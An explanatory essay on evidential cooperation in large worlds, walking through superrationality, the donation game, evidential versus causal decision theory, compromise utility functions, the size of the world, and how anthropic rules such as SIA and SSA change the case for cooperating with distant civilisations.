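# Evidential cooperation in large worlds and its dependence on anthropic assumptions

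## How the argument for cooperating with distant civilisations works

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that we should partly serve the values of civilisations we can never contact, because doing so is evidence that agents who reason like us will serve ours. It combines the view that an act can be rational because of what it indicates, as well as what it causes, with the hypothesis that the universe holds a vast number of thinking beings beyond our reach. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, developed the idea at length under the name multiverse-wide superrationality. CLR's *Overview*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, records the later change of name. "Multiverse" here means any world with very many agents out of causal reach, including a single spatially infinite universe.

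According to the argument, some distant agents probably think about cooperation much as we do but want different things. If we use some of our resources for what they want, we should therefore raise our estimate of how many of them use theirs for what we want. We and they exchange no messages and cannot check on one another.

### The donation game

Oesterheld starts from a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who coined the word "superrationality". Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect), and they may not confer. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own payoff. Each player cares only about her own money, and the players learn from the letter that they think alike about odd problems like this one.

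If m of the other 19 players send C, a player gets 2m dollars for sending C and 2m + 5 dollars for sending D, so D pays $5 more whatever m is. But if all twenty players follow this reasoning and send D, each gets $5, whereas if they all sent C, each would get 19 × $2 = $38. A player who sends D while everyone else sends C gets $43, and a player who sends C while everyone else sends D gets nothing.

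Under causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose an act by what it causes, a player sends D. Her letter has no effect on the other nineteen, so she treats m as a fixed but unknown number. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she picks the act with the best expected outcome, counting what the act is evidence for. The number of C's she expects can therefore depend on what she sends. If the other nineteen are exact copies of her in identical rooms, she expects nineteen C's and $38 if she sends C, but no C's and $5 if she sends D.

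The players need not be copies. Let p be the chance that any given other player cooperates if she cooperates, and q the chance if she defects. Cooperating is then worth 38p and defecting 38q + 5, so cooperating is better when p − q exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

Hofstadter's own argument, in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), appeals to common rationality. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, and nobody suspects a magical link between them. If reasoning alone settles the choice between cooperating and defecting, it settles it the same way for every reasoner, so each need only ask which uniform outcome is better. Hofstadter tested a version on twenty friends, using each friend's single reply as a move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Each would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected.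 Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. Some of the cooperators chose for other reasons. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in a magazine as a defector.

Oesterheld concludes from this that people generally do not reason superrationally in such games. He also thinks the conditions for superrational reasoning seldom hold on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about other people than our own decisions provide. He therefore applies the argument to places about which we have no such evidence.

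### Choosing a policy before the news arrives

Better evidence can do harm, as in one of his variations. A player is about to post her C when a postal worker, who has become almost perfect at predicting these games, tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about what the others will do, so EDT recommends D. But the postal worker is giving everyone similar predictions. Each player defects, and would also have defected if told that eighteen of the others would cooperate.

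An *updateless* agent avoids this by choosing the policy that is best by her prior beliefs, before she learns her own situation. Adopting the policy "send C whatever the postal worker says" is evidence that similar players adopt it too, so she adopts it and keeps to it. The standard illustration is a coin toss run by a reliable predictor. On tails, the predictor asks for $100. On heads, it pays $10,000, but only to someone it predicts would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, though anyone who sees tails would do better by keeping the money. Oesterheld wants cooperators to be updateless because otherwise one who learns that she is on the giving side of a bargain will abandon it, and so will her counterparts.

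A causal decision theorist can secure some of this cooperation by precommitting. If someone will copy her tonight and make the copies play tomorrow, binding herself today to cooperate causes all of them to cooperate. But the inhabitants of distant galaxies were not copied from her after she precommitted, so her precommitment does not affect what they do.

### The chewing-gum objection

The usual objection to acting on evidence is that it leads to foolish choices in *medical Newcomb problems*, where a hidden condition causes both a habit and a disease. In the version Oesterheld discusses, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death from 99% to 89% among carriers and from 11% to 8% among non-carriers, but it is also a sign of having the gene. Someone who acts on evidence would apparently refuse the gum to avoid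 the bad news, and so lose the protection.

Oesterheld replies that the correlation in the gum case comes from a common cause, the gene, whereas players in the donation game correlate because they reason similarly. If their way of reasoning yields C for one player, it yields C for every other player who uses it, so the link is closer to a logical one. Philosophers have built decision theories around that difference, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Wolfgang Spohn's variant of CDT. Under these theories, one chews the gum and also cooperates with one's copies.

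The other reply defends EDT itself. The gene presumably works by giving people a craving. If a person instead decides by reading the study and calculating, that explains her choice, so the choice is only weak evidence about her genes, just as a wet lawn is only weak evidence of rain once one knows that the sprinkler was on. This defence would weaken if the gene also influenced how people calculate. The argument for ECL can still hold in that case, since it needs only *some* sound decision theory on which one cooperates with similar reasoners.

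Philosophers still dispute whether an agent has a reason to cooperate just because her choice is evidence that similar agents will cooperate too. The original puzzle of this kind is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave a smaller, visible prize behind. In the survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% would take both prizes and about 20% would take only the closed box. No experiment can settle the dispute, because when a player and her copy both cooperate and profit, the causal theorist can answer that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that the player would have gained more by defecting.

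### From twenty players to distant civilisations

Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can next add 1 unit to her own goal, or she can found a happy society that makes art and does science, which would add 100 units for agents elsewhere who also value other things. Far away, an art lover lives in a world that is already full of interesting things, but where nobody has paid much attention to wars, lonely people and suffering wild animals. She could relieve this suffering while giving up little of what she values. If each agent pursues only her own goal, she works where her efforts now achieve least. If they reason alike, the suffering reducer's decision to found the society is evidence that the art lover will relieve the suffering, and both goals are better served.

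For this to carry over to real civilisations, several things have to be true of them:

- Some of the agents whose choices correlate with ours must hold values different from ours. Oesterheld expects this because a decision theory is a method for reaching goals of any kind. Twenty sadists playing the donation game for hours of torture would have the same reason to send C as twenty people playing for dollars. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts it, and suspects that agents correlate much more with those who share their values.
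- They must care about the state of the world, and about parts of it far from their own. Nobody here can do anything for an agent who minds only about her own conduct or her own planet.
- Someone must be able to work out roughly what they want. A detailed map of alien ethics is unnecessary, since people help one another every day without being able to describe even their own values precisely.
- Others must have the power to help. Oesterheld invents a species that cares solely about its own members, whose bodies could not exist under our physics. We have no way to benefit them, however well they reason.
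- Helping must create a gain. If a queen wants only paperclips, a king wants only staples and each has a hundred tons of steel, every ton that one gives to the other's project is a ton lost to her own, and they have nothing to trade.

How large must the benefit be? Oesterheld answers for an idealised case. There are n agents whose decisions correlate perfectly, each with a separate goal, and each facing the same two options. One option produces b_u units for the agent's own goal. The other produces b_other units for each of k cooperators picked at random. If our agent chooses the selfish option then all of them do, and she ends up with b_u. If she chooses the generous one then all n of them do, and each of those n acts has a chance of k/n of benefiting her. Her expected return is n × (k/n) × b_other, which is k × b_other. So she should cooperate exactly when

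k × b_other > b_u.

The condition no longer depends on the number of agents or on any preference for one's own values. With k = 1, it is enough that the agent can help a stranger's goal slightly more efficiently than her own. The donation game easily satisfies this condition, since 19 × $2 = $38 is well above $5.

That result depends heavily on perfect correlation. For two players who can each benefit the other, Oesterheld calculates that under imperfect correlation b_other must exceed b_u divided by the amount by which one's own cooperation raises the probability of the other's. If each player is 80% likely to match the other's choice, that amount is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the help must be worth more than five-thirds of what the helper gives up. Across a large world, many weak correlations can add up, so the number of agents matters again.

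### What everyone should maximise

Real agents do not face identical options, and "cooperate" has no obvious meaning when one civilisation has spare energy and another has spare time. Oesterheld's solution is a *compromise utility function*, a single standard that every cooperator applies in her own region. It is a weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions:

u* = λ_1 u_1 + λ_2 u_2 + … + λ_n u_n.

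He gets the form of the sum from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Under this theorem, a compromise must be a weighted sum if it treats risk in the standard way and ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every participant does.

A distant agent can apply this standard without knowing what anyone else is doing, provided that utilities add up across regions. Agent i's utility is then the sum of the contributions from what each agent does in her own region, u_i = u_i,1(a_1) + … + u_i,n(a_n), where a_j is agent j's action. Substituting these utilities into u* and collecting the terms that contain a_j gives agent j's share of the compromise, λ_1 u_1,j(a_j) + … + λ_n u_n,j(a_j), which depends only on her own action. If every agent maximises her own share, together they maximise u*. Utilities add up in this way for someone who wants the greatest total welfare, but not for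 someone who cares about average welfare across the multiverse, or who wants a particular thing to exist at least once and is indifferent to duplicates.

Cooperators who each tilt the weights toward their own values can all end up worse off. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions each sometimes have to choose between x units for themselves and slightly more than x for the other. If both favour themselves, both keep x on those occasions, and over time both end up with less than if they had been impartial. Oesterheld had no general proof that biased weights waste gains. Treutlein (2023) later gave one in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* for additive utilities and smoothly varying trade-offs. It shows that unless all the cooperators maximise the same weighted sum, some other arrangement would leave one of them better off and none worse off.

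Agreeing that the weights should be impartial does not determine their values. Oesterheld proposes that everyone should expect equal gains from the compromise, and mentions scaling each utility function by its variance as a promising way to achieve this. In Treutlein's counterexample, player 1 can give up 1 unit so that player 2 gains 3, and player 2 has nothing useful to offer in return. The two utility functions have equal variance, so maximising the scaled sum requires player 1 to give up the unit, which leaves her worse off than if she had not joined the compromise.

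Treutlein's requirement that each participant expect, by her own beliefs, to gain from the arrangement as a whole is compatible with another of Oesterheld's conclusions, that ECL needs no reciprocity. The agents we help need not be the ones who help us. Oesterheld imagines a long line of players who each choose between C, which gives $5 to the next person, and D, which gives $2 to oneself. No player can repay the one before her. But a player who does not know her position probably has a predecessor who reasons as she does, so her choosing C is evidence that she will receive $5. If the players know their positions and are not updateless, the first defects because she has no predecessor, the second foresees this and defects too, and so on down the line.

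Oesterheld would exclude only agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all. Excluding more agents to suit ourselves would be evidence that others are adopting rules that exclude us. Pretending to cooperate would not help either, because the benefit comes from our decision being evidence of what others decide, and a decision to pretend is evidence that they are pretending too.

### Acausal trade and bargaining under uncertainty

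In *acausal trade*, two agents who cannot communicate each build a model of the other, for instance from its source code, and each cooperates on the condition that the other does. This is circular, because each agent has to predict an agent that is predicting it. Logicians have solved this problem for some pairs of programs. Oesterheld regards superrationality as the easy special case, in which the agents' decisions are correlated because the agents are similar, so neither needs a detailed model of the other. He therefore recommends superrationality to humans, while others discuss acausal trade mostly in connection with superintelligent machines.

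Treutlein thinks the line between working out the correlations and choosing what to do is less clear. To know what my cooperation indicates about an agent similar but not identical to me, I have to work out what that agent would do in a somewhat different situation, and it has to do the same for me. Working out the correlations therefore already involves some of the choosing.

Partly for this reason, he models ECL as a bargaining problem, even though nobody bargains. In a simple case, two agents divide their resources between their two goals. Alice has 10 units and gets steady returns from them, while Bob has 5 units and gets diminishing returns. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is about 3.16. Under the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of their gains, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends about 3.15 on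 hers. This raises Alice's utility to roughly 11.3 and Bob's to roughly 3.84.

His full model adds uncertainty about who else is out there. Each agent has a *type*, meaning her values and circumstances, and holds beliefs about how common the other types are. When the agents are very numerous, what an agent does for her own values at home becomes negligible next to what all the others do, and a compromise benefits her if

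An agent has reason to cooperate when her belief in other types, multiplied by what each of them adds for her, is greater than her belief in her own type, multiplied by what each of its members gives up.

The right-hand side has no counterpart in Oesterheld's symmetric calculation, where every agent had a separate goal. If I cooperate, so do the distant agents who share my values, and my values lose their undivided effort. If I believe that three-quarters of the relevant agents are of my type and a quarter are of another, each of the others must add more than three times what each of mine gives up. Doubts about whether the others reason superrationally have the same effect, because they lower the weight on that type. In Treutlein's example with square-root returns, the gains from cooperation fall roughly with the square of that weight, because there are fewer partners and each side devotes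 less to the other. The gains shrink less with logarithmic returns, which diminish faster.

Cooperation is consistent in this model, but so are other outcomes. Treutlein uses Spohn's concept of a *dependency equilibrium*, a shared set of beliefs under which each agent's action is the best one given what it indicates about the others. He proves that any outcome that makes some agents better off than if everyone acted alone, and none worse off, can be such an equilibrium. Many outcomes meet this condition, and agents who cannot talk have to settle on the same one. He suggests that they look for the solution other reasoners would find most natural. His leading candidate is the Nash solution, which follows from a few plausible axioms, although a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving and compromising among themselves.

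Treutlein takes the correlations between agents as given. His model has a finite number of agents, although he considers an infinite universe the most likely setting for ECL.

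## What the argument needs from the size of the world

Few minds in the universe are likely to be close copies of ours, so our choice is only weak evidence about what any one of them will do. Oesterheld answers that weak evidence is enough if there are very many agents. He supposes that 99.99% of them do not correlate with us at all, since many have probably never heard of superrationality. If a billion others remain, and each is 1% more likely to cooperate if we do, we should expect 10 million more cooperators if we cooperate. These figures imply about ten trillion agents in total. The uncorrelated agents would be free riders, who may gain from our help. Oesterheld accepts this because the benefit to us comes from the agents who do correlate with us.

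On Earth, he thinks, the same reasoning rarely changes what anyone should do. There are fewer agents, so the causal effects of an action count for relatively more. People also meet repeatedly and can reward or punish one another. Tit-for-tat, a successful strategy in repeated games, starts by cooperating and defects only after the other side has defected, so sensible people can cooperate without thinking about correlations.

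What people know about one another matters too. In an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky that Oesterheld cites, players defected 97% of the time when they learned that the other player had defected, 84% when they learned that the other had cooperated, and 63% when they learned nothing. This fits superrational reasoning, because a player's choice is evidence about the other's only while the other's is unknown. However, the standard explanation is that people are irrational.

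Natural selection could in principle favour superrationality. If a planet regularly produced near copies of its inhabitants, in proportion to their winnings in donation games, those who cooperated with their near copies would come to outnumber those who always defected. Families and tribes on Earth resemble this a little, yet most people do not reason superrationally. Oesterheld takes this as a sign that such reasoning was never very useful here, though an inborn tendency to help relatives could have served the same purpose.

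### Small effects on many agents

Because the argument multiplies a small number by an enormous one, it may remind readers of *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you a trillionfold. You think he is almost certainly lying, but the promised sum is so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

Oesterheld replies with the example of a box of 1,000,000 balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any given ball is unlikely to be blue, but the box almost certainly holds between 900 and 1,100 blue balls. Similarly, if our choice has a 1% effect on each of a billion agents and the effects are independent, the number of extra cooperators will be very close to 10 million.

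The reply depends on the balls' colors being independent of one another. Suppose instead that all the balls come from a single batch, and that the factory paints one batch in a thousand entirely blue. The expected number of blue balls is still 1,000, but the box almost certainly contains none. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, which replies to common objections, concedes that the mugging charge would be fair if we believed we had a small chance of influencing everyone and a large chance of influencing no one. It treats this belief as unlikely in anyone who is not already very confident of CDT. But people may also reach it in other ways, for example by doubting that agents with alien values deliberate as we do in the relevant sense. This doubt applies to all such agents at once, so it does not average out across them.

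Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do, but Oesterheld shows that there is a limit to this. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. For a larger group, write 1 for an agent who cooperates and 0 for one who defects, and measure how far two agents vary together by their covariance. Since the variance of the total number of cooperators cannot be negative, the average covariance between two of n agents is at least −1/(4(n − 1)). An average agent's covariances with everyone else therefore add up to at least −1/4, however large the group. Positive covariances can add up to (n − 1)/4, about 250,000 in a group of a million. We could still be unusual agents, with most others tending to do the opposite of what we do, but we have no particular reason to think so.

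### How many agents are enough

A simplified calculation, which uses Oesterheld's assumptions but is not from his paper, gives some idea of how large the world must be. Let N be the number of other agents whose choices correlate with ours, and s the share of them who have our values. Measured by our values, cooperating loses b, and each cooperator with other values adds g on average. If we cooperate, the chance that another agent cooperates rises by c_same if she shares our values and by c_other if she does not.

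We can then expect c_other(1 − s)N extra cooperators with other values, each adding g. Against this, we give up b, and so does each of the c_same·sN extra cooperators who share our values. So we should cooperate if

c_other(1 − s)Ng > b(1 + c_same·sN).

If s = 0.1, g = 0.5, b = 1 and both c's are 0.01, the left side is 0.0045N and the right side is 1 + 0.001N, so N must exceed about 286. If c_other falls to 0.005, N must exceed 800, and if it falls to 0.0025, 8,000. Below about 0.0022, no N is large enough. With c_other = 0.0001, each additional agent adds an expected gain of 0.000045 and an expected loss of 0.001, so a larger world makes cooperation look worse.

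Size therefore matters only up to a threshold. Beyond it, the b we give up ourselves is negligible, and the result depends on the ratio of c_other to c_same, which here must be above two-ninths. When c_other equals c_same, the condition for a very large world is the one Treutlein derived, with beliefs about types in place of shares. The value g = 0.5 is also somewhat suspect, because if ten types of agent are equally common and each cooperator divides her help equally among the other nine, it means that she produces 4.5 units of good for them by giving up 1 of her own.

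The threshold is low enough to cast doubt on one of Oesterheld's reasons for setting Earth aside. If one in ten thousand of the eight billion people alive correlated with us at 1%, there would be 800,000 such agents on Earth, which is enough. The better reason for setting Earth aside is that we know too much about its people for our choices to be even 1% evidence about theirs, and that we can cooperate with them by ordinary means.

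### The physical case for a large world

Oesterheld offers several grounds for believing in a large world, any of which would suffice. The least extraordinary, in his view, is that space is infinite. Astronomers find that space is very nearly flat, and in the simplest flat model it goes on forever. In 2003 the physicist Max Tegmark called the infinite model the most popular. But a flat space can also be finite, like a video-game screen where a player who exits on the right reappears on the left, and a finite curved space looks flat to observers who see only a small part of it.

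His other grounds are more contested. In cyclic models, the universe repeatedly expands and collapses, and civilisations in different cycles never meet. According to the theory of eternal inflation, the burst of very rapid expansion known as inflation keeps producing new universes, some with different physical constants. Under Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches in which different things happen. Everett's view would give even a causal decision theorist some reason to precommit to cooperating, because near copies of her split off all the time. But recently split copies share her values, so they mostly add to sN. Partners with other values would have to come from branches that separated long ago.

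Physicists are divided on all of these. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) polled 1,675 members of the American Physical Society and readers of its magazine. Of these, 50.8% chose inflation as the best explanation of the early universe's uniformity and flatness, and 7.7% chose a bouncing or cyclic universe. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025), conducted at a smaller specialist conference, found 44% for inflation and 8% for a bouncing or cyclic universe. Inflation need not be eternal, so support for the version Oesterheld relies on may be lower.

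In the larger survey, 11.0% chose Many Worlds, near the bottom of the 10% to 50% range that Oesterheld took from earlier polls. To explain the life-permitting values of the physical constants, 19.9% chose anthropic selection in a multiverse, meaning that many universes exist and observers arise only in the suitable ones. Allowing for the 87 people who gave both answers, about a quarter of respondents gave at least one. Most respondents (68.4%) regarded the Big Bang as a theory that leaves open whether time had a beginning, so few of them would rule out earlier cycles because of the Big Bang alone.

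Respondents volunteered for the survey, so the percentages are not estimates for physicists in general. Afshordi and colleagues also did not ask whether space is infinite, which matters most for this argument. A physicist who rejects inflation, cyclic models and the Everett interpretation can still believe that space extends far beyond what we can observe. However, nobody has found life beyond Earth, and if life is rare enough, a very large finite universe could still contain no one for us to cooperate with.

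### Acting as if the world is large

Oesterheld adds that even if we give other civilisations only a 50% chance of existing, we should base our decisions mainly on the possibility that they exist, because our decisions matter much more in that case.

In the example above with both c's at 0.01, suppose either N is 1,000,000 or there are no other agents. If we cooperate in the large world, our values gain an expected 4,500 and lose 1,001, for a net gain of 3,499. If we cooperate in the empty world, they lose 1. Cooperating is therefore better if our credence in the large world is above 1/3,500, or about 0.029%.

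Oesterheld points out that the argument reverses for an average utilitarian, who cares about welfare per head. She divides the large world's gain of 3,499 by its population of about a million, which gives roughly 0.0035, but in the empty world she still loses one unit. She would therefore need a credence of about 99.7% in the large world for cooperating to be worthwhile. These thresholds apply to one's credence after counting one's own existence as evidence, and under some anthropic rules that evidence strongly favours large worlds.

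There is also a wager that favors the small world for everyone. If the world is large and our choices are evidence about strange agents everywhere, we may have no idea whether the overall effect is good or bad. Someone could therefore act as if the world were small, because only in that case does she understand the effects of her choices. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* rejects this because always assuming a world we understand would commit us to many other uncomfortable bets. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who gives it should also be wary of the prudential argument, which likewise bases a decision about how to act on a convenient feature of one hypothesis.

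### The evidentialist's wager

An altruist can handle uncertainty about decision theory in the same way. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that she should usually act on EDT even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted that she would take only B, and is empty otherwise.

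Under CDT you should take both boxes, which saves one more life whatever B contains. Under EDT you should take only B, because you then expect to save 9.9 lives instead of 1.1, a difference of 8.8. With 99% credence in CDT and 1% in EDT, the weighted stakes are 0.99 lives for taking both and 0.088 for taking only B, so you should take both. But suppose that other agents face the same problem and their choices correlate with yours. An altruist also cares about the lives those agents save, so the stakes under EDT rise while those under CDT stay at one life. The weighted stakes become equal when the stakes under EDT have risen by a factor of 11.25, which happens with 1,025 other agents and a 1% correlation, since 1 + 1,025 × 0.01 = 11.25.

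MacAskill and colleagues motivate hedging between decision theories with a case in which box A is certainly empty and box B holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone. Under CDT, it makes no difference whether you also take box A. Under EDT, taking it costs you $0.98 million on average. Even someone who is 90% confident of CDT has nothing to lose by leaving box A, and it would be odd to insist on taking it.

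Hedging also requires a common scale for the two theories. "The Evidentialist's Wager" proposes using the same values for outcomes under both, since the theories differ only in the probabilities they use. This doesn't always favour EDT, because correlations can lower the stakes under EDT as well as raise them. Suppose you are choosing between donations to a charity, and your evil twin will make the matching choice with half as much money for an anti-charity. The stakes under EDT then fall from $9,600 to $4,800, while under CDT they remain at $10,000.

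A harder problem is that someone who is unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure about hedging, then about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues do not claim to have solved this. They conclude only that if one ought to hedge, one should generally act on EDT.

The mugging objection is also stronger against the wager than against Oesterheld's original argument. By the same arithmetic as before, a credence of 0.029% in EDT would be enough to recommend cooperation in the example with a million agents. But EDT is either right for all of those agents or for none, as with the factory's single batch of balls. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts the objection for people who are nearly certain of CDT, but answers that such certainty is unjustified. That answer is plausible, given how divided philosophers are over Newcomb's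 problem. It supports the wager for someone with a credence of 10% or 20% in EDT, but gives little support to the version that works with any credence above zero.

### Infinite worlds

If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many exact copies of you facing the same two boxes. They would save infinitely many lives whether they all took one box or all took both. In standard arithmetic these totals are equal, so an evidentialist has no reason to prefer either choice, and the same is true of cooperating and defecting.

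One solution, from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, is to compare ever larger regions centred on where you are. One world is better than another if, beyond some size, every region contains more value in the first world than in the second. Frank Arntzenius extended the rule to actions by using expected value. As the regions grow, the stakes under EDT increase without limit while those under CDT stay fixed, so any credence in EDT above zero is eventually enough for its recommendation to prevail. For ECL, what we lose by our own act becomes negligible and the ratio of correlations determines whether to cooperate, provided that the share of agents with our values approaches a fixed value as the regions grow.

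This rule conflicts with the *Pareto* principle, under which two worlds with the same people at the same levels of welfare are equally good. If some agents do the opposite of whatever you do, we can rearrange the worlds so that the people they save live closer to you than the people saved by agents who choose as you do. This changes nobody's welfare, but the rule can then favour taking both boxes. Rearrangement also affects s, because the share of an infinite population with our values depends on the order in which we count. Amanda Askell has shown that if we keep Pareto and some other plausible assumptions, we must accept that many infinite worlds cannot be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their claim to people who want to avoid widespread incomparability. They think these people will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

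Oesterheld expects a solution to preserve most of what holds in finite ethics. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* treats infinity as a problem for everyone, since adding a finite good to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged. It lists other approaches that would rescue ECL, including Nick Bostrom's use of hyperreal numbers, which distinguish between infinite sums of different sizes, and giving less weight to observers who take a longer computer program to locate. It also acknowledges that Bostrom's "causal approach", which judges an act by the changes it causes, is especially damaging to ECL. Supporters of ECL therefore cannot fall back on that approach as ordinary altruists can.

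Modal realism, the philosopher David Lewis's view that every possible world exists just as ours does, would supply the largest world. Oesterheld mentions it among his more speculative grounds, but notes that if everything possible happens somewhere whatever we do, no action seems better than another. Hill (2022) shows in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* that the strength of this objection depends on one's decision theory. Suppose that whether you save a child or let the child die, a counterpart in another world does the opposite. One child lives either way, so an evidentialist should be indifferent. A causal theorist can reply that the counterpart's act does not depend on yours, so if you save the child, one more child lives whatever the counterpart does.

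Supporters of ECL cannot use that reply, since they count what their choices indicate about distant agents as a reason for acting. They also cannot compare growing regions, because there are no distances between Lewis's worlds. They could give some worlds more weight than others, perhaps with a discount like the one based on program length, so that counterparts who act as we do might count for more than those who do the opposite. Otherwise, they would do better to base their argument on physics.

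## How beliefs about one's own place in the world change the result

If we are either alone or sharing the universe with a million other agents, and the correlations are 1%, cooperating is worthwhile once our credence in the large world exceeds about 0.029%. That credence must reflect all our evidence, including the fact that we exist and observe what we do. Philosophers disagree about how far this fact favours a world with many observers. They have proposed different rules, called *anthropic principles*, and two people who agree about the physics can reach opposite decisions because they use different rules.

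### Three anthropic rules

Each rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible world by a factor, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a world w, let n(w) be the number of observers in it and n_x(w) the number of those who have exactly our evidence x.

- Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), the factor is n_x(w). A world with twice as many observers who have our evidence gains twice as much weight.
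- Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) with a maximal reference class, the factor is n_x(w)/n(w), the share of the world's observers who have our evidence. A reference class is the group from which we treat ourselves as a random draw, and the maximal one contains every observer.
- Under SSA with a minimal reference class, the factor is 1 if n_x(w) is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. We rule out worlds in which nobody has our evidence and change nothing else.

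DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) shows how the rules are related. The calculation multiplies the chance that I exist in a given world w by the chance that, if I do, I am one of the observers with evidence x. If I could equally well be any observer there, the second chance is n_x(w)/n(w). Someone who thinks she was bound to exist in any suitable world sets the first chance to 1, which gives maximal-class SSA. Someone who thinks she was more likely to exist the more observers there were makes the first chance proportional to n(w), which cancels the denominator and gives SIA. A believer in minimal-class SSA denies that she could have been any other observer.

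Now suppose the large world has a prior probability of 0.01% and contains ten observers, including us, who have exactly our evidence. In the empty world, we are the only observers with this evidence.

| Rule | Factor for the large world | Factor for the empty world | Credence in the large world | Cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 10 | 1 | about 0.1% | yes |
| SSA, minimal class | 1 | 1 | 0.01% | no |
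| SSA, maximal class | about 1/100,000 | 1 | about 0.0000001% | no |

SIA raises the credence because of the ten observers who have our evidence, not the million agents who might cooperate with us. ECL counts agents whose choices correlate with ours, and they may live on a very different planet and have different knowledge and goals. If the large world contained a million of them but nobody else with exactly our evidence, SIA would leave the credence at 0.01%, which is too low.

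The example also stipulates that the lone civilisation in the empty world is ours, which a physical theory would rarely specify. Suppose instead that any given civilisation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of having exactly our evidence, and that one theory predicts a single civilisation and another predicts a million. SIA multiplies the odds of the larger theory by a million. Minimal-class SSA multiplies them by almost as much, because someone with our evidence is about a million times more likely to exist if that theory is true. If the larger theory has a prior of 0.01%, its probability rises to about 99% under either rule. Under maximal-class SSA it stays at 0.01%, because the expected share of observers with our evidence is the same in both theories. So maximal-class SSA does not always count against large worlds, and minimal-class SSA can strongly favour them, though only up to the size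 at which someone with our evidence almost certainly exists.

SIA has no such limit, and this is the usual objection to it. In Nick Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because that theory is already a trillion times more likely. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is still better than SSA and that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. If he is right, the case for ECL depends little on evidence from cosmology. But Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that SIA fails when the expected number of observers is infinite, as it is if we give any credence above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers.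 SIA therefore needs some further rule to work in the most natural setting for ECL.

### Counting the same agents twice

Even in the finite example, the decision to cooperate is odd because it depends on counting the same ten observers twice. The nine other observers with our evidence presumably choose as we do, which lowers the large world's net gain from 3,499 to about 3,490. That figure already includes the choices of all ten observers, but SIA also multiplies the large world's weight by ten because of them, raising our credence in it from the prior of 0.01% to 0.1%. Cooperating has an expected value of about 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 with the higher credence and about 0.35 − 1 = −0.65 with the prior.

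Philosophers usually study this in the *Sleeping Beauty* problem. On Sunday, experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it landed tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. When she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3 under SIA, the *thirder* answer, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. If the only observers are Beauty's waking selves, it should be 1/2 under either version of SSA, the *halfer* answer.

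Rachael Briggs devised a pair of bets that guarantees a loss for a thirder who follows EDT. DiGiovanni states them with a small variable bonus, here set at ten cents. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15.20 on heads and loses $14.90 on tails. She accepts, since it is worth 15 cents on average. Each time she wakes, she can take a bet that loses $19.90 on heads and wins $5.10 on tails. She reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at every awakening, so she would win $10.20 in total on tails. With a credence of 2/3 in tails, she expects (2/3) × $10.20 − (1/3) × $19.90, or about 17 cents, and accepts again. Her combined loss is $4.70 whether the coin lands heads ($15.20 − $19.90) or tails ($10.20 − $14.90), and it approaches $5 as the bonus shrinks.

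A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that look good one at a time but together guarantee a loss. This one works because Beauty uses the extra awakening twice, first to raise her credence in tails and then to double her winnings. With a credence of 1/2, she would expect to lose $4.85 on the waking bet and would refuse it.

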